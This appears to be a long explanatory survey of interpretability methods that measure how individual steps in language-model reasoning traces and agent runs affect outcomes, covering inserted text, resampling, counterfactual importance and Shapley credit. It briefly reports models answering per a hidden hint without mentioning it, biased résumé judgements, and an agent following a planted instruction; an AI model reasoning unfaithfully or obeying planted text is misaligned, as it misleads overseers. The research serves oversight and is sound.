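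These results are compatible with the high detection rate for Opus 4.5. The open models that Wang and colleagues tested, including Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek V3, also had detection rates near zero. Their strongest results came from Claude models, which Napa and colleagues could not test because the interfaces to closed frontier models don't allow insertions into the reasoning. The texts also differed, as Wang and colleagues showed Opus 4.5 a conspicuous tag and an argument against something it consistently preferred, whereas Napa and colleagues changed technical reasoning in its usual place.

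Both studies also found that models rarely mention inserted text unprompted. In a separate experiment with 14 models, Wang and colleagues replaced earlier replies in ordinary conversations and asked the models to continue. The models almost never commented on the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 did so at all.

For open models, explicit detection is probably a minor source of error unless the insertion is plainly off topic. Silent reversion may be a substantial one. Napa and colleagues scored only whether a model reported a modification, so their results don't rule it out, and the open models in the preference experiment sometimes reverted even though they almost never flagged anything.

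### Recovery from corrupted steps

In a larger experiment, reported in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) measured the effect on answers directly. They collected correct traces from nine open reasoning models and cut each one at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length. At each cut they modified the text, usually only the last step, and had the model that wrote the trace generate eight continuations.

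The researchers modified the reasoning in seven ways. In four of them, another model added a correct step, added a wrong step, stated a false mathematical fact, or paraphrased all the reasoning so far. In the other three, the researchers inserted random characters, a Wikipedia paragraph, or the opening of a reasoning trace on an unrelated topic.

In most cases the models recovered almost completely, where recovery means that at least five of the eight continuations reached the correct answer. Early changes did more damage than late ones, and the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) was the weakest. The two strongest models' recovery rates stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps, with room to reason between them.

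Much of this looks like ordinary error correction, and reasoning models are much better at that than earlier models. In a separate test, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, found the first mistake in a multi-step arithmetic trace 90% of the time, while GPT-4 found it 44% of the time. So an unchanged answer after an added mistake is even weaker evidence of post-hoc reasoning now than it was in 2023.

The choice of problems also made recovery more likely, because the researchers kept only those that every model had already solved. This ensures that a failure comes from the modification rather than the problem's difficulty. But it also means that a model can usually redo whatever work the edit spoiled, so nearly every step will appear to have little effect on the answer. There are separate methods for removing a step whose content the model keeps regenerating.

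Inserted text can change the reasoning considerably without changing the final answer, so comparing only final answers would miss the effect. For eight of the nine models, inserting a wrong step lengthened the trace by 9% to 32% on average. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph lengthened it by at least 53% for every model, and by 665% for the smallest.

### Reactions to style

von Recum and colleagues also found reactions that had nothing to do with mistakes. They used a classifier to count sentences that express doubt, such as those beginning with "Wait". In unmodified traces, the rate was about 15%. It rose immediately after most modifications and returned to normal within about five sentences.

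Doubt increased least after a correct step from another model, but it still increased. In one trace, the other model correctly wrote a three-digit number as 500 plus a two-digit number. The original model continued with "Wait, actually, that's correct" and then checked the claim. The comparison is imperfect because the 15% comes from random positions in the traces, and doubt may be more common at the start of a new step even without an edit.

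Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. It removed most expressions of doubt from the earlier text, and the models continued in the same assertive style, with a doubt rate of about 8%. Paraphrasing only the first tenth of a trace shortened it by about 60% for four of five models. Paraphrasing also caused the most consistent loss of accuracy of all seven modifications, although the researchers manually checked 100 paraphrases to confirm that they kept the meaning. If an outside model writes the replacement step, the step's style may therefore affect the answer as well as its content.

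### Uncertainty after unfamiliar text

Inserted text can also make a model less certain about what to write next. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this using entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy is zero when one token is certain, and it grows as the probability spreads over more candidates. For four candidates with probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, it is about 0.85 with natural logarithms.

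The researchers had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts, then ran each model over all the responses. Every model had the lowest entropy on its own text. Overall, they report that entropy was three to four times lower on a model's own generations than on off-policy text. The difference was essentially absent in the smallest models and in a base model, which has no training as an assistant.

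Surprise seems to be part of the explanation. When an appended token was more surprising than the model's own predictions implied, entropy at the next position tended to rise. The researchers also found an internal representation of surprise in Llama-3.1-70B, and strengthening it raised the entropy of the output.

Text that a model wrote can also raise entropy when it is inserted after a different request. The researchers took the opening "Haggis is" from the model's answer to a request to describe haggis, and placed it after a request to think of any food. Entropy over the rest of the response was higher than when the same words followed the original request. The researchers attribute this to the model having already settled on a different food before it began to write.

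Reversion reduces the measured causal effect of an edit, but higher entropy can increase it. Higher entropy spreads the continuations over more possibilities, so answers may change more often simply because the inserted text was unexpected. A researcher therefore can't assume that an edit-and-continue test errs in one known direction.

Asvin G. and Lindsey also asked Llama-3.1-70B to report whether someone had prefilled its answer. After the answer was finished, they could reverse the model's verdict by replacing the stored activations for the user's prompt. Applying only the part of this change along the representations of surprise and entropy had no effect, while applying the rest had the full effect. The model's explicit verdict therefore used a different mechanism from the shift in its uncertainty. This fits the weak correlation between detection and reversion, although higher entropy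 is not the same as reversion. The experiments used short chat replies and older models, so the size of the effect in long reasoning traces is unknown.

### A partial control

A researcher can remove some of these distortions by having the same outside model write two replacements for a step, one correct and one mistaken. Any reaction to unfamiliar style should appear after both, so a difference between the two continuations is better evidence of how the tested model responds to the mistake.

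The robustness experiment allows a rough comparison of this sort, because one outside model wrote both the correct and the wrong steps. For QwQ-32B, a wrong step lengthened the trace by 16% and a correct one by 8%. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the figures were 10% and 1%. For Phi-4-reasoning-plus, both kinds of step lengthened the trace by around 400%, so nearly all of the extra length came from something other than the mistake.

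This control can't remove reactions that depend on content. The mistaken version conflicts with what the model would otherwise have concluded, so it is more likely to trigger correction or reversion. Imitating the model's style more closely won't help much, since rephrasing barely affected reversion in Opus 4.5. When the researcher chooses what the replacement claims, the model may have to continue from a claim it would not have made, which is a reason to let the model sample the replacement itself.

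## How does resampling measure the influence of a step?

Resampling cuts the trace just before a step and has the model write its own replacement for that step, then continue to an answer. Repeating this many times shows which answers the model reaches. A test that takes less compute cuts the trace in the same place but makes the model answer immediately.

### Forced answering

In forced answering, the researcher stops the trace at a chosen point, appends a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", and records what the model answers. A step's score is the change in the answer's probability from just before the step to just after it. The model generates only a few tokens each time, so testing a whole trace takes very little compute.

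The score measures how much a step improves the answer the model would give immediately. Early steps often matter because they lead to later ones. Suppose a model has to count the 4s in the page numbers of a book, and it writes "I'll count the units, tens and hundreds separately." It has no counts yet, so it would guess about as badly after this sentence as before it, and the plan scores close to zero. A later sentence that adds up the counts gets the high score, even if the model would never have written it without the plan.

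Forcing an answer also interrupts the model before it would have stopped on its own. It might have written another hundred sentences and corrected itself, so a wrong forced answer doesn't show that the full trace would have ended in a wrong answer. Full continuations avoid both problems because the model writes out the consequences of a step before it answers.

### Resampling at single tokens

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) used full continuations to look for single tokens that change the outcome. They started from one response by GPT-3.5, an older model that doesn't produce long reasoning traces. At each position they took every token with at least a 5% chance of coming next, up to ten, and sampled 30 continuations from each. They combined the final answers, giving more weight to the more probable tokens.

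In one response, the model had to identify an actress from her date of birth. Resampling from points before the 34th token most often gave the correct answer, Robin Tunney. At that token the response named Mia Sara instead, and resampling from later points almost always gave Mia Sara. Other turning points looked trivial. In a school mathematics problem, the most likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening parenthesis or the word "by".

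The share of responses with at least one abrupt change ranged from 0% on coin-flip puzzles to 63% on a task of joining the last letters of names. Analysing each response took about a million tokens, even though the responses were much shorter than a modern reasoning trace. Working with sentences leaves fewer positions to resample from, and a sentence is easier to interpret than a parenthesis.

### Counterfactual importance

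Bogdan and colleagues developed the sentence-level version in *Thought Anchors*. They call the result counterfactual importance, and they calculate it in four stages:

1. Keep the trace up to and including the sentence, sample 100 continuations and record the answers.
2. Cut the trace just before the sentence and sample 100 continuations. Each one starts with a new sentence in place of the original.
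3. Discard the continuations whose new sentence means the same as the original.
4. Calculate the KL divergence between the remaining answers and the answers from the first stage.

In the notation of Macar and colleagues, who use the same measure,

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i) \,\big\|\, p(A_{S_i})\,\big],$$

where $S_i$ is the original sentence, $T_i$ is the new one, $A_{S_i}$ is the answer when the model keeps the original, and $A'_{S_i}$ is the answer after resampling. The sign $\not\approx$ means that the two sentences differ in meaning.

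Bogdan and colleagues compared meanings with an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The cosine similarity of two lists is close to 1 when the sentences are alike. The median similarity across all pairs of original and resampled sentences was 0.8, and they counted a resampled sentence as different if it fell below that. About half of the resampled sentences therefore count as different, but the share varies by sentence type.

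The third stage selects continuations by what the model wrote, which normally risks confusing correlation with causation. It is safe here because all continuations from a cut share the same prefix, and only the random draws determine which sentence comes next. The earlier résumé example lacked this safeguard, because traces with and without "Therefore, the answer is no" had different text before that point.

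### An example with invented counts

Suppose a problem has two plausible answers, 12 and 15, and a researcher tests one sentence with 200 continuations.

| Continuations | Answer 12 | Answer 15 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence kept | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sentence resampled, same meaning | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Sentence resampled, different meaning | 16 | 24 | 40 |

After the filter, 40% of the resampled continuations give 12, compared with 80% when the model keeps the sentence. The importance is

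$$0.4 \log \frac{0.4}{0.8} + 0.6 \log \frac{0.6}{0.2} \approx 0.38.$$

Without the filter, the resampled answers would split 64 to 36 and the divergence would be only 0.07. Most of the replacements were paraphrases of the original step, which led to the same answers and hid the effect of the other replacements.

Bogdan and colleagues suggest that an unfiltered score may overestimate the influence of sentences that the model tends to rewrite in similar words. The example suggests that it underestimates their influence, because including paraphrases that lead to the same answers as the original can only move the score towards zero.

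### Plans and calculations

Bogdan and colleagues applied both tests to the 20 traces described earlier, which the model R1-Distill-Qwen-14B produced while working on competition problems from the MATH dataset. Another model labelled each sentence by its function. Calculations made up 33% of the sentences, recalled facts 20%, plans 16%, and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking, 14%.

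Resampling gave the highest scores to plans and uncertainty, while forced answering gave them to calculations. An 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama showed a similar pattern under resampling. This is probably because most of the calculations follow from the plan once a model has chosen one. If resampling removes a calculation, the model will usually redo it, but if resampling removes the plan, the model may choose a different one.

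The answer may have needed the calculations despite their low scores. Resampling a step like 17 × 4 seldom gives a different result, and Bogdan and colleagues found that calculations produced fewer different alternatives than plans did.

The meaning filter could make this worse. "17 x 4 = 68" and "17 x 4 = 58" differ by one character, so an embedding model may well score their similarity above 0.8. The filter would then discard the wrong calculation as a paraphrase of the right one. A filter that compares the numbers as well as the wording would be safer for mathematical traces.

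The model solved these problems only some of the time, so the answer often depended on which approach it happened to take. Plans may have less influence on problems where every sensible approach works.

### The base-16 problem

One of the traces works out how many bits, or binary digits, the base-16 number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19. Counting four bits for each of the five base-16 digits gives 20, but the first 6 needs only three bits because 6 is 110 in binary.

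In sentence 8 (numbered from zero), the model calculated 5 x 4 = 20. The share of continuations reaching 19 fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. It rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model suggested working out the number's value in decimal ("Alternatively, maybe I can calculate the value"). Sentence 13 had the highest counterfactual importance in the trace.

Forced answering missed sentence 13 because the only answer in the text at that point was still 20. The model didn't finish the decimal conversion until sentence 33, and the answer 19 first appeared in sentence 41. Keeping the later text fixed would probably have missed sentence 13 too, because that text contains the whole decimal calculation.

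Bogdan and colleagues list five of the sentences the model wrote when they resampled sentence 13. In one, the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and then answered correctly. In another, it started from the fact that 6 is 0110 in binary, and that continuation failed. The first is nearly a paraphrase of the original sentence, so counting it as a replacement would have understated how much deciding to use decimal mattered.

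### How one sentence affects another

The same continuations can show whether a sentence makes a particular later sentence more likely. Bogdan and colleagues call this sentence-to-sentence importance. For an earlier sentence $i$ and a later sentence $j$, it is

$$\text{importance}(i \to j) = P(\text{a sentence like } j \text{ appears} \mid i \text{ kept}) - P(\text{a sentence like } j \text{ appears} \mid i \text{ resampled}),$$

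where "like" means a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The score can be negative, which means that the earlier sentence makes the later one less likely.

In one trace, the model had to find how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. Its plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of a sentence like "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. Its later remark that the difference seemed large raised the probability of several checking sentences by 0.25 to 0.32. A sentence that added up all the 4s lowered the probability of one later check by 0.22.

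These links show a sentence's effects even when the answer stays the same. In this trace, the model calculated a difference of 89 instead of the correct 90, and the doubts it expressed led to more checking but did not correct the mistake. If the model usually confirmed 89 anyway, a score based only on answers would show little of the doubts' effect.

The published procedure for these links keeps continuations in which sentence $i$ returns as a paraphrase, so it probably understates many of the links. Masking the model's attention to a sentence is another way to look for them, but it changes the model's internal computation instead of the text.

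### Sampling error at 100 continuations

An answer rate estimated from $n$ independent continuations has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $p$ is the true rate. With 100 continuations and a rate near 50%, this is 5 percentage points. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 7 points, so it has to exceed 14 points to pass the usual 5% significance test. If every sentence in a 144-sentence trace had no effect at all, about seven would still pass by chance.

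The meaning filter increases the error because it removes resampled continuations. The standard error of the difference is about 9 points if 50 continuations remain and about 17 if 10 remain. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their scores become unreliable when fewer than about ten remain, which is most likely for sentences that the model nearly always repeats, such as calculations.

KL divergence also can't be negative, so random errors raise the average score instead of cancelling out as they would in a signed difference. With 100 continuations on each side, a sentence with no effect gets an average score of about 0.01 if there are two common answers and about 0.09 if there are ten. Scores from problems with different numbers of answers are therefore hard to compare unless the researcher subtracts this background level.

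In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) tested the square-root rule on real continuations. They sampled up to 1,000 continuations per position and compared separate subsets of them. The error followed the rule almost exactly, so quadrupling the number of continuations halves it. With enough continuations, the answer distribution changed smoothly along most of the trace and abruptly at only a few points. Many of the ups and downs in a plot made from 20 continuations per position are therefore noise.

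### Moving a hinted trace to a prompt without the hint

Macar and colleagues also used resampling to study influences that a trace never mentions. They gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that always favoured a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of that answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose one trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

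They then removed the hint from the prompt and gave the model the first sentence of the hinted trace, then the first two, and so on, sampling 100 continuations at each length. If $g(i)$ is the share of continuations that give the hinted answer after $i$ transplanted sentences, then sentence $i$ contributes $g(i) - g(i-1)$.

The share usually rose gradually along the trace, without a jump at any one sentence. In slides for a March 2026 talk, Macar and colleagues describe this as having no single pivot point. They also found that "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen the hint, which suggests that the hint made the model less likely to reconsider.

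The gradual rise explains why testing one sentence at a time can miss a hint's effect. Suppose the share rises from 20% to 100% over 50 sentences. The average sentence adds 1.6 points, far less than the 7-point standard error of a single comparison, but the total rise of 80 points is easy to detect.

The rise alone doesn't prove that the hint caused it. The researchers chose traces that ended in the hinted answer, so the share had to be high by the end, whatever led the model there. Traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would make a useful comparison. If their curves rose in the same way, the gradual shape would be common to wrong answers in general, not specific to hints.

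Macar and colleagues call the hinted traces "nudged reasoning", meaning that the hint biases many small decisions, such as which fact to recall and whether to backtrack. They contrast this with the view that the model's answer is fixed from the start and the trace is written to justify it, although they accept that their results partly fit that view too. The curve can't easily distinguish between these explanations. If the answer was fixed at B from the start, the model might write a one-sided argument, and each additional sentence could make a model without the hint more likely to choose B. The experiment measures how the text affects a model without the hint, so it doesn't show when the original model's answer became fixed.

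The transplanted text is also slightly off-policy, because the model wrote it after a different prompt. Without the hint, the model didn't immediately backtrack from the text, which suggests the mismatch was small. But some continuations may still have returned to the usual answer, which would make the hint's influence through the text look weaker than it was.

### The cost of testing a whole trace

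Testing every sentence of an average trace takes 144 sets of 100 continuations, or 14,400 in total. Each set is used twice, which halves the number needed, because continuations that start just before one sentence also keep the sentence before it. If the continuations are about as long as the text they replace, they average half of the trace's 4,200 tokens, for a total of about 30 million tokens per trace. Macar and colleagues name this amount of computation as the main limitation of resampling and consider the method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it works.

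Averaging across neighbouring positions can save tokens because the answer distribution mostly changes smoothly along the trace. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow and colleagues first look for abrupt changes, which divide the trace into segments, and then average neighbouring positions within each segment. On a small reasoning model, five continuations per sentence with smoothing were as accurate as about 25 without it. With smoothing, 30 continuations were as accurate as about three times as many without it, but at 100 smoothing made almost no difference.

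Smoothing helps least near the largest changes, the positions that matter most, where it was marginally worse than the raw data. Skipping positions also makes the results less accurate near abrupt changes. Widening the gap between tested tokens from 4 to 16 more than doubled the error there. A first pass that uses widely spaced cuts to save compute can therefore miss a turning point.

These results come from two 8-billion-parameter models answering multiple-choice questions, with continuations of at most 1,536 tokens. According to the paper, an autonomous AI agent did the research and wrote the first draft under human direction, so independent replication would be particularly useful.

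*Thought Anchors* and similar methods need hundreds of continuations per prompt. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* reports a way to avoid generating them for each new trace, using small probes to predict a sentence's importance. Even an accurate probe would reproduce the errors in the resampling scores used to train it, including any caused by the meaning filter.

### Spreading the continuations over many traces

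A researcher studying a type of sentence doesn't need a precise score for each example of it. Macar and colleagues relied on this in their résumé study, in which Qwen3-8B assessed résumés for a mid-level job in information technology. They used eight résumés on which the model's decisions varied, and gave each one four names that suggested a Black or White man or woman.

For each combination of résumé and name, they generated 500 traces. They then sampled just one continuation from each sentence of each trace. After replacing names and pronouns with neutral words, they sorted the sentences for each résumé into 32 clusters by similarity. The effect of a cluster $C$ is the average change in the rate of yes decisions after the model writes one of its sentences:

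$$\text{Effect}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{s_i \in C}\big[\,p(\text{yes} \mid s_1 \dots s_i) - p(\text{yes} \mid s_1 \dots s_{i-1})\,\big].$$

One continuation gives only a yes or a no, so the estimate for a single sentence is nearly useless. Its standard error is about 71 percentage points when both rates being compared are near 50%. Averaging over a cluster of 500 sentences from different traces reduces the standard error to about 3 points.

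Sentences describing the candidate as overqualified were among those that pushed the decision most strongly towards no. Information unrelated to the job, such as a candidate speaking English and Spanish, also tended to make a no more likely, even when it sounded positive.

The researchers then compared traces for Black women and White men, the two groups whose interview rates differed most. Sentences that appeared more often for Black women tended to have a more positive effect on the decision. The correlation was weak but statistically significant (0.25, p = 0.004), and its direction matched the bias that earlier research had found in the decisions. A name can change which arguments the model brings up even when the trace never mentions ethnicity or gender.

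In a separate regression, the sentences that appeared in a trace accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference between the two groups. The regression did not use resampling, so it is weaker evidence of causation than the cluster effects. A sentence may predict the decision because both depend on something earlier in the trace.

Pooling also has disadvantages. The same sentence may help a candidate in one trace and hurt them in another, which the average would hide. Sentences about the same subject can end up in one cluster even if they make opposite claims, such as that the candidate has enough experience or lacks it. The comparison also does not filter continuations by meaning, so it may include ones that start before the sentence but make the same argument anyway, which pulls the estimated effect towards zero.

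A cluster effect can show that a model tends to penalise overqualified candidates, but not that a remark about seniority was the reason for a particular rejection.

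## Why is a resampled continuation hard to compare with the original?

To find out why a particular run failed, a developer might redraw one step and see whether the outcome changes. The model then rewrites everything after that step with new random draws, so the outcome can change even if the step had nothing to do with the failure.

Suppose that in the arithmetic example the model had mistakenly written "68 + 5 = 74" on the last line. A researcher redraws the first sentence, "I should multiply first", and the new trace ends in 73. The model would probably have added correctly on a second attempt even with the first sentence unchanged, so the new answer doesn't show that the first sentence caused the mistake. Redrawing an irrelevant early step also redraws the decisive later step, which Shah calls a confound.

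### Failed runs that succeed on a second attempt

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured how often this happens with language-model agents. They simulated the back office of an online shop, where an agent handles refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. They collected 62 failed runs on tasks that the agent had failed in at least two of three attempts. They restored each run to the state before a randomly chosen step, repeated the agent's original action and let the agent continue. It completed the task 27.7% of the time, although they had changed nothing.

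Someone who compared these continuations with the original failures would attribute an improvement of 27.7 percentage points to an action that hadn't changed. The simulated shop is deterministic, and the researchers checked that every tool response matched the original before the agent took over, so the recoveries must come from the agent's new random draws.

The recovery rate also depends on where the run restarts. When runs restarted from the first irreversible action, such as a refund or an e-mail, the agent succeeded only 3.5% of the time, partly because the researchers had discarded runs that recovered easily from that point. In one run that failed over an e-mail to the customer, repeating the original action at step 34 led to success in none of five continuations, while repeating the one at step 42 led to success in three. A later restart probably helps because the agent keeps its earlier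 correct work. Applying the same correction for luck to every step would therefore be wrong for most of them.

Canale and Soulis instead sample five continuations after the replacement action and five after the original action at the same step, which they call a paired placebo, and subtract the placebo's success rate from the replacement's. On this measure the random restarts score −0.6 points. Comparing with the placebo also reveals harmful replacements. For the run with the e-mail problem, one model proposed a larger refund at step 42, and none of the five continuations succeeded. This looks like no effect when compared with the original failure, but three of the five placebo continuations succeeded, so the replacement lowered the success rate by 60 points. Five continuations are enough for an average over 62 failures, but far too few to judge one replacement precisely.

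### Later sentences without counterparts

Resampling also makes it hard to say which later steps changed. If the model replaces "17 x 4 = 68" with "10 x 4 = 40", it may then write "7 x 4 = 28" and "40 + 28 + 5 = 73". The original addition, "68 + 5 = 73", has no equivalent in this trace because the model merged it with another calculation. Comparing the traces line by line would pair that addition with "7 x 4 = 28".

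This is why Bogdan and colleagues match later sentences by similarity, which can produce false matches and miss real ones. False matches are more likely in a long continuation because it has more sentences that could match by accident. For example, "Let me check that" may match a sentence about checking a different result. A real match may be missed if the continuation reaches the same intermediate result in wording that scores as dissimilar.

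*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) avoids both difficulties by testing a single decision of an agent. It keeps the run up to that decision, edits the context the model sees, and compares samples of the decision with and without the edit. Sampling stops at that decision, so later draws can't affect the comparison. But the test can't show whether a different decision would have changed the outcome of the task.

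### A filler step with the same score as a decisive one

The four-step chain shows how redrawing makes the steps hard to tell apart. The original run was (0, 1, 1, 1), and step 1, the retrieval, decided its outcome of 1. Step 3, the tool call, copies the retrieval nine times out of ten. Steps 0 and 2 are filler.

If a researcher redraws step 0 and everything after it, the retrieval becomes a fair coin flip again and the expected outcome falls from 1 to 0.5. Redrawing from step 1 has the same result, so Mahale scores both steps at −0.50. Redrawing from step 2 leaves the retrieval at 1, but the redrawn tool call may reverse it, so the expected outcome falls to 0.95. Redrawing only the tool call has the same effect, so steps 2 and 3 both score −0.05.

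Mahale proves that these ties occur on every run of the chain. To see why, write the score for redrawing from step $k$ as

$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid a_0, \dots, a_{k-1}\,] - y,$$

which is the average outcome given the steps before $k$, minus the original outcome. The original value of step $k$ enters only through $y$, and $y$ is the same for every step. Moving on to step $k+1$ adds $a_k$ to the steps held fixed and changes nothing else. If $a_k$ is filler, fixing it doesn't affect the average, so it gets the same score as the step after it.

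In a reasoning trace, several empty remarks before a decisive sentence would all get the same score as that sentence. Sampling more continuations would make the estimates more precise, but the scores would still be tied.

### Comparing two sets of fresh continuations

The ties disappear if the researcher compares two sets of continuations with each other instead of with the original outcome. One set keeps the step at its original value, the other reverses it, and the model redraws all later steps in both. Mahale doesn't report this comparison, but the expected outcomes in the last two columns follow from the definition of the chain.

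| Step | Role | Redrawn and compared with the original run | Outcome with the value kept | Outcome with the value reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Filler | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | Retrieval | −0.50 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 2 | Filler | −0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 3 | Tool call | −0.05 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Random variation in later steps now affects both sides of the comparison equally, so it no longer looks like an effect of the step being tested. The filler steps have no effect, while the retrieval has an effect of 0.90 and the tool call 0.50. Counterfactual importance uses the same kind of comparison.

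However, this comparison describes what usually happens after a step, and the original run may have been unusual. The comparison ignores everything that happened after step 1 in that run, so the values for the retrieval would still be 0.95 and 0.05 even if the tool call had reversed its effect. Similarly, if a plan raises a model's chance of solving a problem from 40% to 80%, it would get credit for 40 percentage points even if the model abandoned it in the original run and found the answer another way.

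Individual comparisons are also noisy. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) compares simulated fires with and without one firefighting agent's contribution. When the two simulations used independent random draws, the agent's credit was negative in 47% of 65,536 comparisons, so the sign of a single comparison was nearly random.

Using the same draws in both simulations changed the variance of the credit but not its expected value, because the researchers averaged over new draws in either case. But Mahale shows that when the reference point is one finished run, reusing that run's own draws changes the quantity being measured, and the filler steps in the chain score exactly zero.

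### Blaming the latest step that still matters

Shah uses the original run as the reference point. For each step, the method redraws that step and everything after it many times, then calculates a confidence interval for the change in the outcome. To break ties, Shah attributes the failure to the latest step whose interval excludes zero. Shah calls this step the point of commitment, because redrawing only later steps no longer rescues the run.

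In the earlier example of the support agent that follows a hidden instruction, the rule attributes the failure to the decision to issue a refund, not to the payment call or the confirmation. It also identified the decisive middle step of an artificial three-step process. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object that the method was validated only on two synthetic models, and note that there is no reported figure for how often a replayed run repeats the original actions.

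Mahale applied the rule to 60 runs of the four-step chain, and it selected the tool call every time. In 52 of those runs, the retrieval had the largest effect under a measure that redraws a step but reuses the original draws for later steps. The two methods agreed in the other eight.

Both answers are defensible. The tool call was the last point at which the outcome could have gone differently, so it is a sensible place for a final check. But the tool call usually acts on what the retrieval returned, so an engineer looking for the source of a bad outcome would do better to start with the retrieval.

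Other researchers define the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would change the outcome, a convention that Pakhomov and Nijkamp trace to the Who&When benchmark. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Correcting either step can correct the outcome. The decisive step is step 5 under this definition, but it would be step 40 under the latest-step rule if resampling the refund sometimes gave the right amount.

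Using the latest-step rule, a researcher who samples more continuations may also blame a later step in the same run. In the original run of the chain, redrawing the tool call lowers the expected outcome by only 0.05, and a typical 95% interval doesn't exclude zero until there are about 35 continuations. With ten, the researcher would usually blame the retrieval instead.

### Splitting the credit with Shapley values

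The latest-step rule can identify only one step, but some failures need two mistakes. Shah tested this with an artificial process that fails only if steps 0 and 1 both go wrong; step 2 has no effect. The published figures imply that steps 0 and 1 each go wrong 30% of the time when resampled.

In the failed run, steps 0 and 1 had both gone wrong. Redrawing from step 0 also redraws step 1, so the probability of failure drops from 1 to 0.09, a change of 0.91. Redrawing from step 1 leaves step 0 wrong, so the probability drops only to 0.30, a change of 0.70. Step 0 gets more blame only because it comes first. The two effects also add up to 1.61, although redrawing the entire run lowers the probability of failure by only 0.91.

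Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a total among contributors whose effects depend on one another. Let $v(S)$ be the probability of failure when the researcher holds the steps in the set $S$ at their original values and redraws all the others. Starting with no steps held, the researcher adds them one at a time in some order and records how much each addition raises $v$. A step's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

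$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \big[\, v(S_i \cup \{i\}) - v(S_i) \,\big],$$

where $n$ is the number of steps and $S_i$ contains the steps that come before $i$ in that order.

For the two-step failure, holding step 0 before step 1 raises the probability of failure from 0.09 to 0.30, a contribution of 0.21. Holding it after step 1 raises the probability from 0.30 to 1, a contribution of 0.70. Step 0's average contribution is therefore 0.455, and step 1's is the same. Shah estimated the values from a random sample of orders and obtained 0.44, 0.45 and about 0 for the three steps. The estimates add up to 0.909, compared with the exact total of 0.91.

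Shapley values also help when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the outcome, because changing one at a time then shows no effect for either. Sharma (2026), in *CausalLoss-Fin*, planted such pairs in a simulated payment system, where an agent loses money because messages arrive late or not at all. Repairing the messages one at a time identified none of the 70 pairs. Shapley values identified all of them, as did a search for the smallest set of messages whose joint repair removed the loss. The same situation arises in a reasoning trace when a model derives its answer by two independent methods. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't fully deal with such cases.

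*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, by Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), uses a related value in reinforcement learning to separate the effects of an agent's policy from luck in its environment. Shapley values can also divide credit among the steps of the four-step chain. The same calculation, with the expected outcome in place of the probability of failure, gives the retrieval 0.35, the tool call 0.15 and the filler steps 0. These add up to 0.50, the amount by which the original outcome exceeded the average.

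But some of these calculations require the researcher to redraw the retrieval while holding the tool call at 1. Of the 16 sets of steps that a researcher can hold in this chain, 11 keep a step after redrawing an earlier one. Shapley values therefore reintroduce the mismatch caused by keeping the later text fixed. In a real trace, the researcher may not even know where to put a held sentence, because the redrawn text around it may take a different approach.

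The method also takes a lot of compute. For a trace of 144 sentences and 100 continuations per set, a single order requires 14,500 continuations, about as many as resampling at every sentence. A usable estimate requires averaging over many orders.

### Steps that never vary

Redrawing a step can't measure its influence if the model writes the same thing every time, so a result of zero doesn't show that the step has no effect. Mahale made the tool call in the chain always copy the retrieval. Every measure of the tool call's effect then became exactly zero, although the call still determined half of the outcome. Sharma evaluated only deterministic programs, for which redrawing an action "changes nothing at all".

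Reasoning traces contain many steps that the model is likely to repeat when resampled, such as easy calculations, familiar facts and numbers copied from the question. If the question contains a wrong figure, the model may copy it into every continuation, and the sentence that repeats it will appear to have no influence. The same sentence may also have a measurable effect at one temperature or top-p value and none at another.

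Redrawing the support agent's payment call probably had no effect because the agent nearly always makes the payment once it has decided on a refund. Blocking the call would still have prevented the refund. The latest-step rule assigns blame to the decision because it was the last step that could vary, which doesn't show that the payment call was unimportant.

Mahale recommends reading each effect alongside the change rate, the share of redraws in which the step came out differently. A zero effect is informative if the step changed in half of the redraws, but not if it never changed. Even if none of 100 redraws differ, the true change rate could still be as high as 3%, and the effect of any rare alternative step would remain unknown.

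When a step never varies across resamples, the researcher can force an alternative. Sharma replaced each of the agent's actions with other actions and recorded how much loss the best replacement would have avoided. This is practical for an agent with eleven tools, but a sentence has no such short list of alternatives, and a handwritten alternative has the same problems as other inserted text.

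## How can a step be removed if the model writes it again?

After a researcher resamples a sentence, the model may write the same idea again a few lines later. The outcome then changes less than it would if the idea had stayed out. Counterfactual importance does not account for this because it checks the meaning of only the replacement sentence.

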